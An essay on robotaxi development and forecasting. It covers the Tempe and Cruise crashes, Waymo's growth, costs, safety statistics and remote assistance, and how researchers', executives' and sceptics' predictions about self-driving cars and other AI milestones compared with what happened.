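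Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that Waymo's San Francisco outage looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. He was more worried about what might come next, and argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should now require proof that the cars can cope with an earthquake.

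Waymo responded by sending its cars information about power cuts so that they can cross junctions where the traffic lights are out more decisively. This should prevent the same jam, but people will also check fewer of the cars' decisions. Brooks compares these checks to a debugging feature, and thinks engineers should normally remove the need for one before deploying at this scale.

### Whether such a car is driverless

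Koopman (2026) thinks the companies are avoiding the issue. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, he writes that all robotaxis have remote drivers, and that what matters is whether the car and its remote assistant are safe together. Markey's office argues that frequent remote help would undermine the companies' claims of autonomy. Karpathy says of the person in the driver's seat that "we've moved them to somewhere where you can't see them", though he admits he does not know how Waymo's system works.

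Waymo answers that its assistants do not watch over the cars. Nobody is waiting to brake if a child runs into the road. The car has to brake on its own, and if it loses its connection, it is meant to find a safe place to stop. It therefore counts as driverless under SAE's standard, unlike the test cars of the 2010s, in which a person had to notice the danger in time.

But advice can influence the driving more than the companies suggest. They all told Senator Edward J. Markey that their software would ignore dangerous instructions, but his office cites a federal investigation which found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after a remote assistant gave the car wrong information. The assistant was not driving, but the car would probably have stayed behind the bus without that answer.

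Waymo has the better argument on the narrow question of who drives, because the software makes every decision that must be made within a second or two. Its critics are right that the service still depends on people, including for work that has little to do with driving. Brooks describes an app through which Waymo pays people about $20 to go to a stranded car and do small jobs, such as closing a door that a passenger left open. A taxi driver does such things without anyone counting them as part of the job, much as radiologists did more than read scans.

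## Closures from 2018 and the robotaxi services that followed

A person at the wheel was supposed to catch the software's mistakes in the test cars of the 2010s. That arrangement failed in Tempe, Arizona, on the evening of 18 March 2018, when an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road. Over the next seven years, Uber, Ford and General Motors all gave up building robotaxis, for somewhat different reasons.

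### What investigators found in Tempe

The National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, published its findings in November 2019. The car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software labelled her variously as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the label changed, the software discarded the record of her movement and started predicting her path from scratch. Uber's engineers had not designed it to account for pedestrians away from a crossing.

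Uber's software predicted the collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had built in a one-second delay before hard braking because false alarms were common, and it had disabled Volvo's own emergency braking while its system was driving. The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

At about 43 miles per hour, a car covers 350 feet in 5.6 seconds, and hard braking on a dry road can stop it in roughly 90 feet. Full braking that started only 1.2 seconds away would still have reduced the speed at impact to around 16 miles per hour.

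The test driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had a television show playing on her phone and had been looking away from the road for about a third of the trip. The investigators named her inattention as the probable cause. They also blamed Uber's "inadequate safety culture", because the company had cut the crew from two people to one and rarely checked whether its drivers were watching the road. They criticised Arizona for weak oversight too. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

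A person crossing a road at night is an ordinary event, not a rare edge case. The *New York Times* reported days after the crash that Uber's cars in Arizona were struggling to average 13 miles between interventions, when Waymo was reporting about 5,600 in California. The two companies counted interventions differently, but that could not plausibly explain a 400-fold gap, and Uber's programme was much further behind than its spending suggested.

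### Uber and Ford stop paying

Uber stopped testing for nine months after the crash and left Arizona, but in April 2019 Toyota, the parts maker Denso and SoftBank agreed to invest $1 billion in its self-driving unit at a value of $7.25 billion. Then the pandemic cut demand for Uber's rides while the company was trying to become profitable. In December 2020 Uber transferred the unit and $400 million to Aurora, the startup that Chris Urmson had co-founded after leaving Google, in return for a stake of about 26 percent.

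Uber's former chief executive had called self-driving technology existential for the company. Uber now takes part by letting passengers in Austin and Atlanta book Waymo's cars through its app.

Ford closed Argo AI in October 2022, after Argo failed to attract new investors, and wrote off $2.7 billion. Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, said that "profitable, fully autonomous vehicles at scale are a long way off" and that Ford would not necessarily have to create the technology itself. Ford moved the money to level 2 and 3 driver assistance, which it could sell in ordinary cars within a few years.

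Farley's reasons were mainly money and time. Waymo had been running driverless taxis for two years by then, so he could hardly have meant that they were impossible. His forecast about profits still looks sound four years later, though giving up also meant that Ford would not own a service if one succeeded.

### Cruise's accident and what it told regulators

Cruise got further than Uber or Argo. Brooks credits it with the first regular service in a major city's downtown. In August 2023, California allowed it to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour.

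On 2 October a human driver hit a woman there and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked, but it hit her and stopped with her underneath. Its software misidentified the collision as a side impact, and the car began to pull over, as is normally sensible after a crash, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise's staff knew about the dragging before they met regulators the next day. They tried to play a video of the whole event, but a poor internet connection may have prevented some officials from seeing it, and the staff did not describe the dragging aloud. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate found no proof of a plan to deceive the regulators, but criticised the company's leaders and their "us versus them" attitude to officials. California's DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying the company had misrepresented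 the safety of its technology. Cruise then stopped driverless operations nationwide, and its chief executive resigned in November. A year later the company admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false accident report, and agreed to a $500,000 fine.

General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on the company. It cited the time and money needed to expand and the growing competition. Cruise had lost more than a year and much of its credibility with regulators because of the accident, while Waymo kept adding passengers. But the accident alone does not explain the decision, because Cruise had resumed testing with drivers.

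Uber, Ford and General Motors each needed the money for their main business. Alphabet, Waymo's parent, could absorb losses of this size for longer, which probably helps explain why Waymo survived. Waymo also had better cars than Uber and avoided an accident like Cruise's.

### Waymo's fifteen cities

When Waymo opened its driverless rides to the public in October 2020, the service covered about 50 square miles of suburbs near Phoenix. It then expanded slowly. InsideEVs' *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year* counts three cities with commercial service at the start of 2025: Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles. By February 2026 there were ten such cities, and in September Las Vegas became the fifteenth.

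The number of cities overstates how many people can use the service, because Waymo usually begins by inviting people from a list.

| How people get a ride | Cities |
|---|---|
| Anyone can use Waymo's app | Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Nashville, Dallas, Houston, San Antonio, San Diego, Tampa |
| Through Uber's app | Austin, Atlanta |
| Waymo began by invitation in 2026 | Miami, Orlando, Denver, Las Vegas |

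Hawkins (2024) reported in *Waymo's robotaxis are now available to everyone in Los Angeles* that Waymo dropped its waiting list in the city in November 2024, having already done so in Phoenix and San Francisco. Most of the other general openings came within four months of one another. Waymo's *From the road* (2026) announced the Nashville opening in June. Waymo opened to everyone in Dallas on 4 August, after carrying nearly 150,000 people from its waiting list, and in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa on 14 October. According to 商傳媒's *Waymo自駕計程車駛入拉斯維加斯 成美國第15座營運城市* (2026), the company expected to open fully in Las Vegas within one or two months of its September launch.

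Most of the cars are still in the oldest markets. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) cites Bloomberg estimates of more than 1,200 cars in the San Francisco area, 900 in Los Angeles and 500 in Phoenix, about two-thirds of a fleet of roughly 4,000. Houston had just over 50, and Denver only dozens. The Phoenix service now covers about 350 square miles, seven times its 2020 area.

Waymo's territory can also shrink. On 5 November 2026, three of its cars drove into a closed construction zone on a motorway south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. California's DMV barred the cars from the state's motorways on 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo pointed out that nobody had been hurt in the construction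 zone, but stopped carrying passengers on motorways in all five areas where it had done so.

It was the second such halt in a year. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes an earlier one in May, after more than a dozen intrusions into closed motorway work zones. Waymo had returned to the motorways at the end of July believing it had fixed the problem. Roadworks are common, so the company cannot dismiss these failures as rare bad luck. Waymo still carries passengers on ordinary streets.

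### Rides, empty miles and losses

| Date | Waymo's paid rides per week |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | About 50,000 |
| August 2024 | More than 100,000 |
| April 2025 | 250,000 |
| February 2026 | More than 400,000 |
| March 2026 | 500,000 |
| November 2026 | More than 500,000 |

At the end of 2025, Waymo (2025) said it was on a path to a million rides a week by the end of 2026. Its co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, repeated the target in February, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Co-CEO Outlines Path to 1 Million Weekly Trips in 2026* (2026). To meet it, rides would have had to grow about 9 percent a month for the rest of the year. On 17 November a spokesperson still put weekly rides at "over half a million", so Waymo would have to roughly double them in about six weeks.

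The true figure may be higher than that phrase suggests. FutureSearch, a forecasting service, estimates it at 550,000 to 700,000, because the fleet and its mileage have both grown since spring. Waymo made some of the most accurate forecasts about opening in new cities, but it was too optimistic about ride growth. Even 700,000 would leave it far short of its target.

California publishes the best independent figures, and Hubbard (2026) analyses the latest in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides there in September 2026, about 50 percent more than a year earlier. This was about 357,000 rides a week, or around 70 percent of the national total if the weekly total was slightly above 500,000.

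The cars in California averaged roughly 21 rides each a day over the quarter, if Bloomberg's fleet estimates are about right. Waymo's 2018 plan for a million trips a day would have required 50 per car.

Waymo's cars drove 47.9 percent of their California miles without a passenger between July and September, up from 41.1 percent in the previous quarter. Some empty driving is unavoidable because a taxi has to reach its next passenger, but miles with no ride assigned rose by half in one quarter while rides fell by 3 percent. Hubbard suggests that Waymo may have added cars faster than it gained customers, or used cars to prepare new areas for service.

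The same records list 161,824 stops at which remote staff helped a car, or one every 206 miles. That is much less often than the help "every few miles" that Brooks mentions, but the two could both be true because staff also answer requests while the cars are moving.

Alphabet reports Waymo's profit or loss only as part of the results of its Other Bets division. Hong reports that the division made an operating loss of $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.43 billion a year earlier. Its revenue grew only 8 percent over the same period.

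Sacra, a research firm, estimated in February that Waymo was earning $355 million a year, which works out at about $17 a ride. If Waymo accounted for half of the division's latest loss and gave 500,000 rides a week, it lost nearly $160 on each ride. Much of that would be spending on research and new cities, so it does not mean that each extra trip costs Waymo $160 more than the fare. Still, Waymo would need far more rides, or much lower spending, to break even.

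### How the crash rate compares with human drivers

In 2025, Kristofer Kusano and other Waymo employees published the most detailed peer-reviewed comparison of Waymo's crashes with those of human drivers, in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. Their study covers 56.7 million miles driven without anyone at the wheel in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin through January 2025.

The comparison of Waymo with human drivers left out motorways and counted Waymo's crashes regardless of fault, using the reports that companies must file with the federal government. The human crash rates came from police records in the same areas and were adjusted to match the parts of each city where Waymo drove most. The human rate for minor injuries was also raised, because people don't report all such crashes to the police.

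Waymo's cars were in 85 percent fewer crashes that caused a suspected serious injury or death. Such crashes are rare, so the margin of error was wide, ranging from about 40 to nearly 100 percent fewer. The cars were also in 92 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 96 percent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions.

These differences are too large for small errors in the method to explain. The human rate includes drunk drivers and old cars, so the study does not show that Waymo is safer than a sober, attentive person in a new car. But the ordinary mix of drivers is the relevant comparison for a city deciding whether to allow robotaxis. The insurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo on a separate comparison of liability claims over 25.3 million miles and found 92 percent fewer injury claims. Insurance claims depend on fault and don't rely on police records, so the agreement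 between the two methods strengthens the evidence for Waymo's safety.

The evidence is less complete for the service as it operated in late 2026. The cars had passed 300 million autonomous miles by October, according to Fraga (2026), in *Waymo supera 300 milhões de milhas autônomas, mas prejuízo dispara*. Kusano and colleagues therefore studied less than a fifth of that distance, and none of the motorway driving that California has now stopped. Waymo has more recently reported 94 percent fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries. California's records show 6.0 collisions of any kind per million miles in the third quarter, the lowest rate in seven quarters.

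Three hundred million miles is slightly more than the 275 million that Kalra and Paddock calculated a fleet would have to drive without a death to show it was as safe as human drivers. That test no longer applies, because Waymo cars have been involved in fatal crashes. In San Francisco in January 2025, for example, a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo. With so few deaths, the rate depends heavily on whether researchers count crashes like this one.

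A low injury rate also leaves out other harms, such as a blocked fire engine, which may not appear in crash statistics. In January 2026 federal investigators were looking into Waymo cars that had driven improperly around stopped school buses in Austin.

### Tesla, Zoox and the Chinese services

In January 2026, seven months after its first paid rides in Austin, Tesla began carrying some passengers there without an employee in the car. That month Brooks called the service a "facade" and said Tesla was not on a path to a real robotaxi service. Tesla has since expanded to six metropolitan areas, so his verdict now looks too strong, although the company remains far behind Waymo.

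Nevada has approved up to 5,000 Tesla robotaxis for the county around Las Vegas, compared with 1,000 for Waymo, according to 商傳媒. These are limits on deployment over twelve months, so they are weak evidence of which company has the better technology or how many cars will be on the road.

Zoox, which Amazon owns, carries passengers in a small vehicle with no steering wheel or pedals. It opened to the public in Las Vegas in September 2025, about four years after the date Ford had promised for a taxi of this kind. Rides were free at first, but Zoox was charging for them by the time Waymo arrived in the city a year later. Zoox also runs a smaller service in San Francisco. Brooks considers it a very distant second to Waymo.

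The Chinese services had reached a scale similar to Waymo's by late 2025. By its own count, Baidu provided 3.1 million fully driverless rides in the third quarter of that year and more than 250,000 in one week that October. No published safety comparison of its cars is as detailed as those of Waymo's cars. Two smaller companies, Pony.ai and WeRide, each had about 1,000 robotaxis around the end of 2025. WeRide began commercial driverless rides in Abu Dhabi that November.

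### How late the limited service came

The length of the delay depends on how much service counts as keeping the promise. The table uses three deadlines from the promises of 2012 to 2016: Brin's five years, the common target of 2020, and Ford's date of 2021. Service from any company counts, not only from the one that made the promise.

| Service | First available | Against Brin (September 2017) | Against the end of 2020 | Against the end of 2021 |
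|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open to the public in one suburban area | October 2020 | 3 years late | On time | 1 year early |
| Open to everyone in a big city | June 2024 | 7 years late | 3½ years late | 2½ years late |
| Running in ten metropolitan areas | February 2026 | 8½ years late | 5 years late | 4 years late |

The second row is the fairest general measure, because the Phoenix suburbs had little of the traffic found in cities. In June 2024 Waymo dropped its waiting list in San Francisco, where the streets are crowded and steep. By that measure, a limited robotaxi service came about three and a half years after the date most people remember.

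In 2016 nuTonomy forecast driverless taxis in ten cities by 2020. Waymo reached ten metropolitan areas (third row) about five years after that deadline, with some still open only by invitation. The companies that made the promises usually took longer or never delivered. Ford and General Motors have no robotaxi service, and nobody can yet buy the car that Nissan promised for 2020.

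## Surveys, bets and scorecards: who forecast well

In May 2016, the month BMW promised a self-driving car for 2021, researchers from Oxford, Yale and AI Impacts began asking machine learning specialists when machines could do various human jobs. The median answer for driving a truck was 2027. The specialists answered confidentially, so unlike BMW they could not use a date to impress investors or recruit engineers. Surveys like this one, and bets with fixed terms, are better evidence of what informed people believed than announcements are.

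### The 2016 survey of researchers

For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues contacted 1,634 people who had published at one of two leading machine learning conferences the year before the survey, and 352 of them (21 percent) responded. The invitation did not mention the subject, so that people with strong views about it would not be more likely to reply.

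For jobs, Grace and colleagues asked when machines could do the work "better and more cheaply than human workers". The date of 2027 therefore means that the combined answers gave a 50 percent chance that somebody could build such a truck by then, whether or not it was in use. To get the date, they fitted a probability curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves and found the year in which the average reached 50 percent.

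Some respondents gave the year by which an event had an even chance of happening, and others gave the probability that it would happen within a fixed number of years. The two sets of answers should have agreed, but often they did not. Levermore (2023), who later scored the survey, gives the example of a computer-made hit song. Respondents asked for a year put the even chance ten years away, while those asked for a probability gave only 27.5 percent within ten years.

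The respondents' long-range forecasts were inconsistent. They expected machines to beat people at every task in 45 years but to be able to do every job only in 122 years, although jobs consist of tasks. Those who had studied in Asia expected machines to beat people at every task in 30 years, while those who had studied in North America expected it in 74. The two groups' forecasts for truck driving differed by less than half a year, so that forecast depended little on which of them Grace and colleagues surveyed.

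The researchers' date was six or seven years later than the dates Ford, BMW and others were announcing for cars. It may still prove slightly early, because although Aurora has hauled freight in Texas without a driver since 2025, nobody has yet shown that a machine can do the whole job more cheaply than a person.

### Which milestones came early and which came late

Grace and colleagues also asked about 32 narrower tasks. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year of deciding to try. The table compares some of the median forecast dates with what happened.

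| Task | Median date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Play Angry Birds better than the best people | 2019 | Late: not done by February 2023 |
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2020 | On time, in 2019 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 2022 | Late: not done by February 2023 |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players using only video of the screen | 2022 | Late: not done by February 2023 |
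| Transcribe accented speech in a noisy place | 2024 | Slightly early |
| Write simple Python programs | 2024 | Early |
| Write a good high-school history essay | 2026 | About three years early |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2050 | About 25 years early |
| Prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals | 2060 | More than 30 years early, at least for the proofs |

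The last entry needs its qualification because the task included thinking up the theorems, and people posed most of the problems that AI systems solved in 2026. A model from the Chinese company DeepSeek scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam contest problems, compared with 90 for the best human entrant.

Levermore scored all 32 tasks in February 2023, using the answers of those who had named years. He judged that ten had happened, against about nine that the researchers' probabilities implied. His judgements were partly subjective, and he thought the true number could be anywhere from 7 to 15. He then calculated a Brier score, the usual measure of accuracy for forecasts with probabilities:

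Brier score = average of (p − o)²

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25. The researchers scored 0.21. They would have done worse if they had expected everything to take 1.5 times as long (about 0.27) or to happen 1.5 times sooner (0.29), so on average they judged the pace of progress about right.

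The researchers were less good at judging which tasks would come first. A forecaster who had given every task the same 31 percent chance, the share that came true, would also have scored 0.21, though nobody could have known that share in 2016. Levermore thinks the researchers had some idea of the order, because the score worsened to 0.31 when he shuffled their forecasts among the tasks. But he shuffled them only once, and the average over all possible shuffles is about 0.27, so their advantage was smaller than he suggests.

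By his table, the researchers had given eight tasks at least an even chance of being achieved by then, and AI had achieved four of them. The other four were folding laundry and playing three kinds of computer game. AI had also achieved six of the tasks they had thought less likely, including writing Python, transcribing speech and answering open-ended questions.

Forecasting errors have grown since 2023, and the largest have been too pessimistic. The researchers expected progress in mathematics to take decades longer than it did, though they were several years too optimistic about laundry. Robots still have trouble using their hands, and in January 2026 Brooks described the grasping in humanoid robot companies' own videos as "painfully slow".

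### How the researchers changed their minds

In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues repeated the survey with 738 researchers in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. The forecast date for truck driving moved into the 2030s. Dates also moved later for 15 of the 18 tasks they compared with the 2016 survey. Some of these had to move because the original date had passed by 2022, as with the forecast that a machine would win at poker in 2020.

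The general forecast moved earlier instead. In 2016 the researchers gave machines an even chance of beating people at every task by 2061. In 2022 they changed the date to 2060, and in 2023, sixteen months later and after the release of ChatGPT, they changed it to 2047.

Even then they underestimated mathematics. In October 2023 they gave AI at least an even chance of doing 33 of 39 tasks within ten years. The six exceptions included proving publishable theorems and solving a long-standing open problem, but AI systems were proving open conjectures within three years.

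### Industry leaders and their slipping dates

People who work on driverless vehicles have pushed back their forecasts more steadily. The consultancy McKinsey has surveyed them three times. According to McKinsey's *Autonomous vehicles moving forward*, the dates they gave in 2023 were on average two to three years later than those from 2021. The third survey reached 91 decision-makers in January 2025, according to Washinmura's *Autonomous Driving* (2026). McKinsey's *Where to next?* reports that the dates had slipped by another one to two years by then.

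| Product | Expected in 2023 | Expected in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Robotaxis at large scale worldwide | 2029 | 2030 |
| Level 4 driving in cities for private cars | 2030 | 2032 |
| Fully autonomous trucks | 2031 | 2032 |

The two slips add up to three to five years. At most four years passed between the first survey and the third, so the typical product still seemed about as far away in the third survey as in the first. The respondents were forecasting large-scale use, which requires a company to make money as well as remove the driver. Robotaxis were already running when they answered, so they were not making the mistakes of 2016.

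McKinsey suggests the respondents had underestimated the cost of going from testing to commercial service, including the work of handling rare driving situations. Their estimates of the cost of developing autonomous trucks rose by 50 to 60 percent between the last two surveys. They also became less hopeful about private cars. In 2023, 52 percent expected the mass market to move to level 3 or higher. In 2025, 39 percent did, and 49 percent expected most buyers in 2035 to have an advanced form of level 2, which a driver must still supervise.

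Forecast dates for self-driving trucks may soon stop slipping. Heavy Duty Trucking, a trade publication, reports that McKinsey's specialists no longer see those dates moving back by two or three years at a time. That would be a real change, but people in the industry have reasons to say the wait is nearly over, and only a fourth survey can test the claim.

### Christiano's bets on ten cities

Early in 2016, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano bet at even odds that people would be able to hail self-driving cars in ten American cities by July 2023. He made about a dozen such bets because nearly everyone he talked to disagreed with him. He put the chance at 60 percent in April 2016 and at less than half by 2018. He lost every bet, and in July 2023 he thought only Phoenix clearly met his terms.

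Christiano wrote then that the story of wild overoptimism did not match his experience. Most of the people he had asked in 2016, in technology companies and universities, thought 50 percent was too high. Three of them, who worked on self-driving cars, said it seemed crazy. He had studied the subject for only 10 to 20 hours.

This is the most direct account of what insiders said in private when the promises were at their height, but it is weak evidence. He was recalling conversations from seven years earlier and did not report the probabilities the others gave. Someone looking for people to bet against will also hear more from those who disagree. Still, the three engineers' view fits what Chris Urmson of Google and Gill Pratt of Toyota were saying in public around then.

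Looking back, Christiano thought he should have said 30 to 40 percent, and that 10 percent would have been about as unreasonable as 60. Later events partly support him. Robotaxis took just under ten years from April 2016 to reach ten cities, about a third longer than his bets allowed, and that period included a pandemic and Cruise's accident. The people who bet against him were right about July 2023, but winning does not show that they had a better date in mind, because someone who expected robotaxis in 2060 would have won the same money.

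He also made a new forecast in July 2023. His median date for when the public could hail a self-driving car in ten of the 50 largest American cities was January 2026. For a stricter version, in which the cars could handle more than half of the commutes in each city, his median was January 2027.

On 24 February 2026, Waymo began carrying members of the public in Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando (Waymo, *Ready to Ride*, 2026), bringing its total to ten metropolitan areas. Orlando is not one of the 50 largest cities, so nine of these count towards Christiano's forecast. Zoox had been open in Las Vegas since September 2025, and Christiano's terms do not specify a company, so the count reached ten one to two months after his median date. Including San Jose, which lies inside Waymo's San Francisco Bay territory, would make it eleven.

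The new passengers in February needed an invitation. If a city counts only when anyone can book a ride, Waymo reached the total later. It opened Miami and Orlando to everyone on 15 April, and the general openings of 14 October brought the total to at least ten. By that count, his forecast was about nine months too early, but still closer than nearly any company's forecast in the 2010s.

The stricter version will probably not come true by its date. Waymo had about 50 cars in Houston this autumn, far too few to serve most of the city's commuters.

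Christiano had an easier task in 2023 than in 2016 because he was predicting how fast an existing service would spread. But Waymo had the same advantage, and it is still likely to miss its own target of a million rides a week this year.

### Brooks's scorecard for himself

Rodney Brooks, who keeps the tally of executives' missed forecasts, published his own forecasts on 1 January 2018 and grades them every New Year. Most take the form "no earlier than" a given year. This favours a sceptic, because such a forecast fails only if the event happens before that year and counts as a success even if the event never happens.

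| Brooks's forecast | No earlier than | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A motorway lane reserved for driverless cars | 2021 | Right: there is none |
| A driverless taxi service in a major American city, with fixed stops and limits on hours and weather | 2021 | Right: Cruise began paid rides in San Francisco in 2022 |
| Such services in 10 major cities | 2025 | Right: 2026 |
| Such services in 50 of the 100 largest cities | 2028 | Likely to be right |
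| A driverless taxi that picks up and drops off anywhere within its area | 2032 | Wrong by about eight years, unless remote help disqualifies Waymo |
| Driverless taxis on every street of Greenwich Village in New York and Cambridgeport in Massachusetts | 2035 | Open |

Brooks's two successful taxi forecasts are impressive. In 2018 many companies were still promising self-driving taxi services for 2020 or 2021. Brooks was one year early on both forecasts, which is nearly ideal for a "no earlier than" date. (Waymo opened near Phoenix in October 2020, a few weeks before 2021, but in suburbs.) Waymo would have to grow from 15 cities to 50 during 2027 to prove his 50-city forecast wrong.

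He also wrote in 2018 that the next big thing in AI after deep learning would arrive no earlier than 2023, and that somebody had already published the key paper. In 2023 people came to see language models as that next big thing, and the paper behind them dates from June 2017. Brooks admits that he had no idea it would be language models and that he was lucky with the year. Language models are also deep networks, so they extended deep learning rather than replacing it.

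Only the forecast for 2032 is in dispute. By 2024 Waymo was taking people around San Francisco much as Uber does, and a year later Brooks wrote that the service "looks and feels like" the one he had forecast for 2032. He added a category called "hemming and hawing" to his scorecard instead of counting the forecast as a miss. The category is for cases in which something seems to have arrived but depends on people whose role the companies do not disclose.

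Brooks's main defence is again the remote staff. He gives an example from November 2025, when a delivery lorry was parked outside his house with a long load sticking out behind it. An empty Waymo tried three times to squeeze past, and each time Brooks walked towards it to make it back up. Finally it turned and drove away up the hill. Brooks infers that a person had told it where to go.

But Brooks's 2018 prediction included no condition about remote help. It compared the service passengers would get with what Uber, Lyft and ordinary taxis already offered. Adding a condition afterwards is what Brooks criticises companies for doing when they redefine "self-driving".

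He has a second defence, based on his own wording. In about two dozen rides in 2025, he found that Waymo chose where to pick him up and rarely dropped him exactly at his door. If "arbitrary" locations means any address, the service still falls short. But he had described the earlier, limited kind of taxi as using marked stops, like a bus, and Waymo's service is much closer to a door-to-door taxi. The fairest grade is that his forecast was too pessimistic, though slightly less so because passengers may still have to walk a little.

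Brooks at least judges the executives' forecasts and his own by the same rule. If a service that relies on remote help doesn't count, none of the executives' forecasts whose dates have passed came true, and his own forecast for 2032 still stands. If it does count, about four of those forecasts came true and his was wrong. A fair comparison can use either rule, but must apply it to both Brooks and the executives.

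His only forecast about a market for finished products was that electric cars would reach 30 percent of American sales no earlier than 2027. Enthusiasts called him a pessimist, but the share in 2025 was around 8 percent, which shows that he was not simply gloomy. The forecast is safe by the rules of his scorecard, but he now calls himself an extreme optimist on this point.

### A bet on level 5 by 2030

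John Carmack, a programmer best known for the game *Doom*, and Jeff Atwood, a founder of the programmers' website Stack Overflow, made a bet in 2022 that is still open. Under the terms in Atwood's *The 2030 Self-Driving Car Bet*, Carmack wins if cars that meet SAE level 5 are commercially available to passengers in any of the ten most populous American cities by 1 January 2030. The loser gives $10,000 to a charity of the winner's choice, and the two men may adjust the sum for inflation.

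They seem to have tried hard to avoid ambiguity. They named a standard and added that the car must perform "all driving tasks under all conditions", apart from natural disasters and emergencies, with no attention from the passenger. Yet the terms leave room for argument. Waymo already serves the public in six of the ten cities, and its passengers only choose a destination. Carmack has not won because Waymo's cars work only in mapped areas and not in all weather, which makes them level 4.

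A robotaxi that could handle every street in Los Angeles on any day of the year would still be level 4 if it could not leave the city. A resident might think Carmack had won the bet, but Atwood could point to the standard and refuse to pay. With three years left and no level 5 car in sight, Atwood is the favourite. Atwood said he was betting on the difficulty of the problem, not against the technology, and that he would celebrate if he lost.

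### When the sceptics were wrong

In *The New Division of Labor* (2004), the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane doubted that a computer could turn left across oncoming traffic. They wrote that it was "hard to imagine discovering the set of rules" that would reproduce what a driver does. They had good reason for doubt, since no vehicle finished DARPA's desert race that year.

Levy and Murnane were right that nobody could write down the rules for driving, but they wrongly assumed that a computer would need written rules. A neural network could learn from examples instead.

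Google's 2010 test cars, often cited against Levy and Murnane, still had an engineer on board. As late as 2018, the technology site The Information reported that Waymo's vans had trouble with left turns across oncoming traffic near the company's base in Chandler. The public could not ride through one without a driver until 2020. Levy and Murnane gave no date, so it is hard to say how wrong they were, but a reader who took them to mean "not for a generation" would have been misled.

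A later group of sceptics expected another AI winter. In May 2018 Filip Piekniewski, a computer vision researcher, published the essay *AI Winter Is Well on Its Way*. He argued that deep learning did not improve in proportion to the computing power companies devoted to it. Writing two months after the crash in Tempe, he considered self-driving cars the biggest blow to its reputation. In January 2020 the BBC asked whether another AI winter was about to begin.

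Five months later OpenAI released GPT-3. It was built much like its predecessor but had more than a hundred times as many connections. It could do many tasks the earlier model could not. In November 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted the shapes of proteins about as accurately as many laboratory measurements. ChatGPT followed two years later. Deep learning had improved with scale, which Piekniewski had thought it would not do.

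The sceptics of 2018 did better on driverless cars, an industry that went through something like its own AI winter. It was a mistake to judge the whole field by that industry.

### Experts or executives?

The case that experts were wildly overoptimistic rests mostly on public statements. Two groups that didn't have to please shareholders were more cautious. The researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed expected self-driving trucks well after the years that carmakers were advertising, and as of 2023 their forecasts for other tasks had been about right on average. Christiano's acquaintances thought the chance of self-driving cars in ten cities by 2023 was less than even.

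But experts and executives were overlapping groups. Hinton and Ng, who were among the most distinguished researchers in the field, both made forecasts that failed. nuTonomy, which promised driverless taxis in Singapore by 2018, was founded by two robotics specialists from MIT who understood the engineering as well as almost anyone but were also raising money.

The survey is also a limited defence because its respondents were mostly academics who studied machine learning in general, and probably few had worked on cars. They also estimated when a laboratory could build something, which is easier to predict than when a company will sell it. McKinsey surveyed people who worked in the industry, and they were too optimistic about large-scale use three times in a row, or nearly so, even after the early promises had failed.

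A forecaster's enthusiasm for AI is, on its own, a poor guide to their accuracy. When the policy researcher Miles Brundage scored his own AI forecasts for 2017, he got a Brier score of 0.22, hardly better than the 0.25 he would have got by always saying 50 percent. In *Review of my 2017 Forecasts* (2018), he reports that he did worst where he had relied on a few bullish experts or a sense that a subject was fashionable, and better where he could extend a numerical trend. Epoch AI, a research group, found that people who expect human-level AI by 2030 predicted 2025's AI progress about as well as people who expect it later.

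Executives and headline writers therefore deserve most of the blame for the dates the public remembers. Specialists deserve some too, because those who doubted the dates mostly said so in private conversations and confidential questionnaires, while those who believed them spoke at conferences and founded companies.

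## Whether the self-driving case is a guide to other AI forecasts

People who doubt forecasts of rapid automation often point to driverless cars. By 2015 driving looked nearly solved, and companies with billions of dollars expected to solve it fully within about five years. A driverless taxi service open to everyone in a crowded city took several years longer, and nobody yet sells a car that can drive itself everywhere. Other kinds of work look nearly solved now, so the doubters conclude that forecasts about them should be trusted less too.

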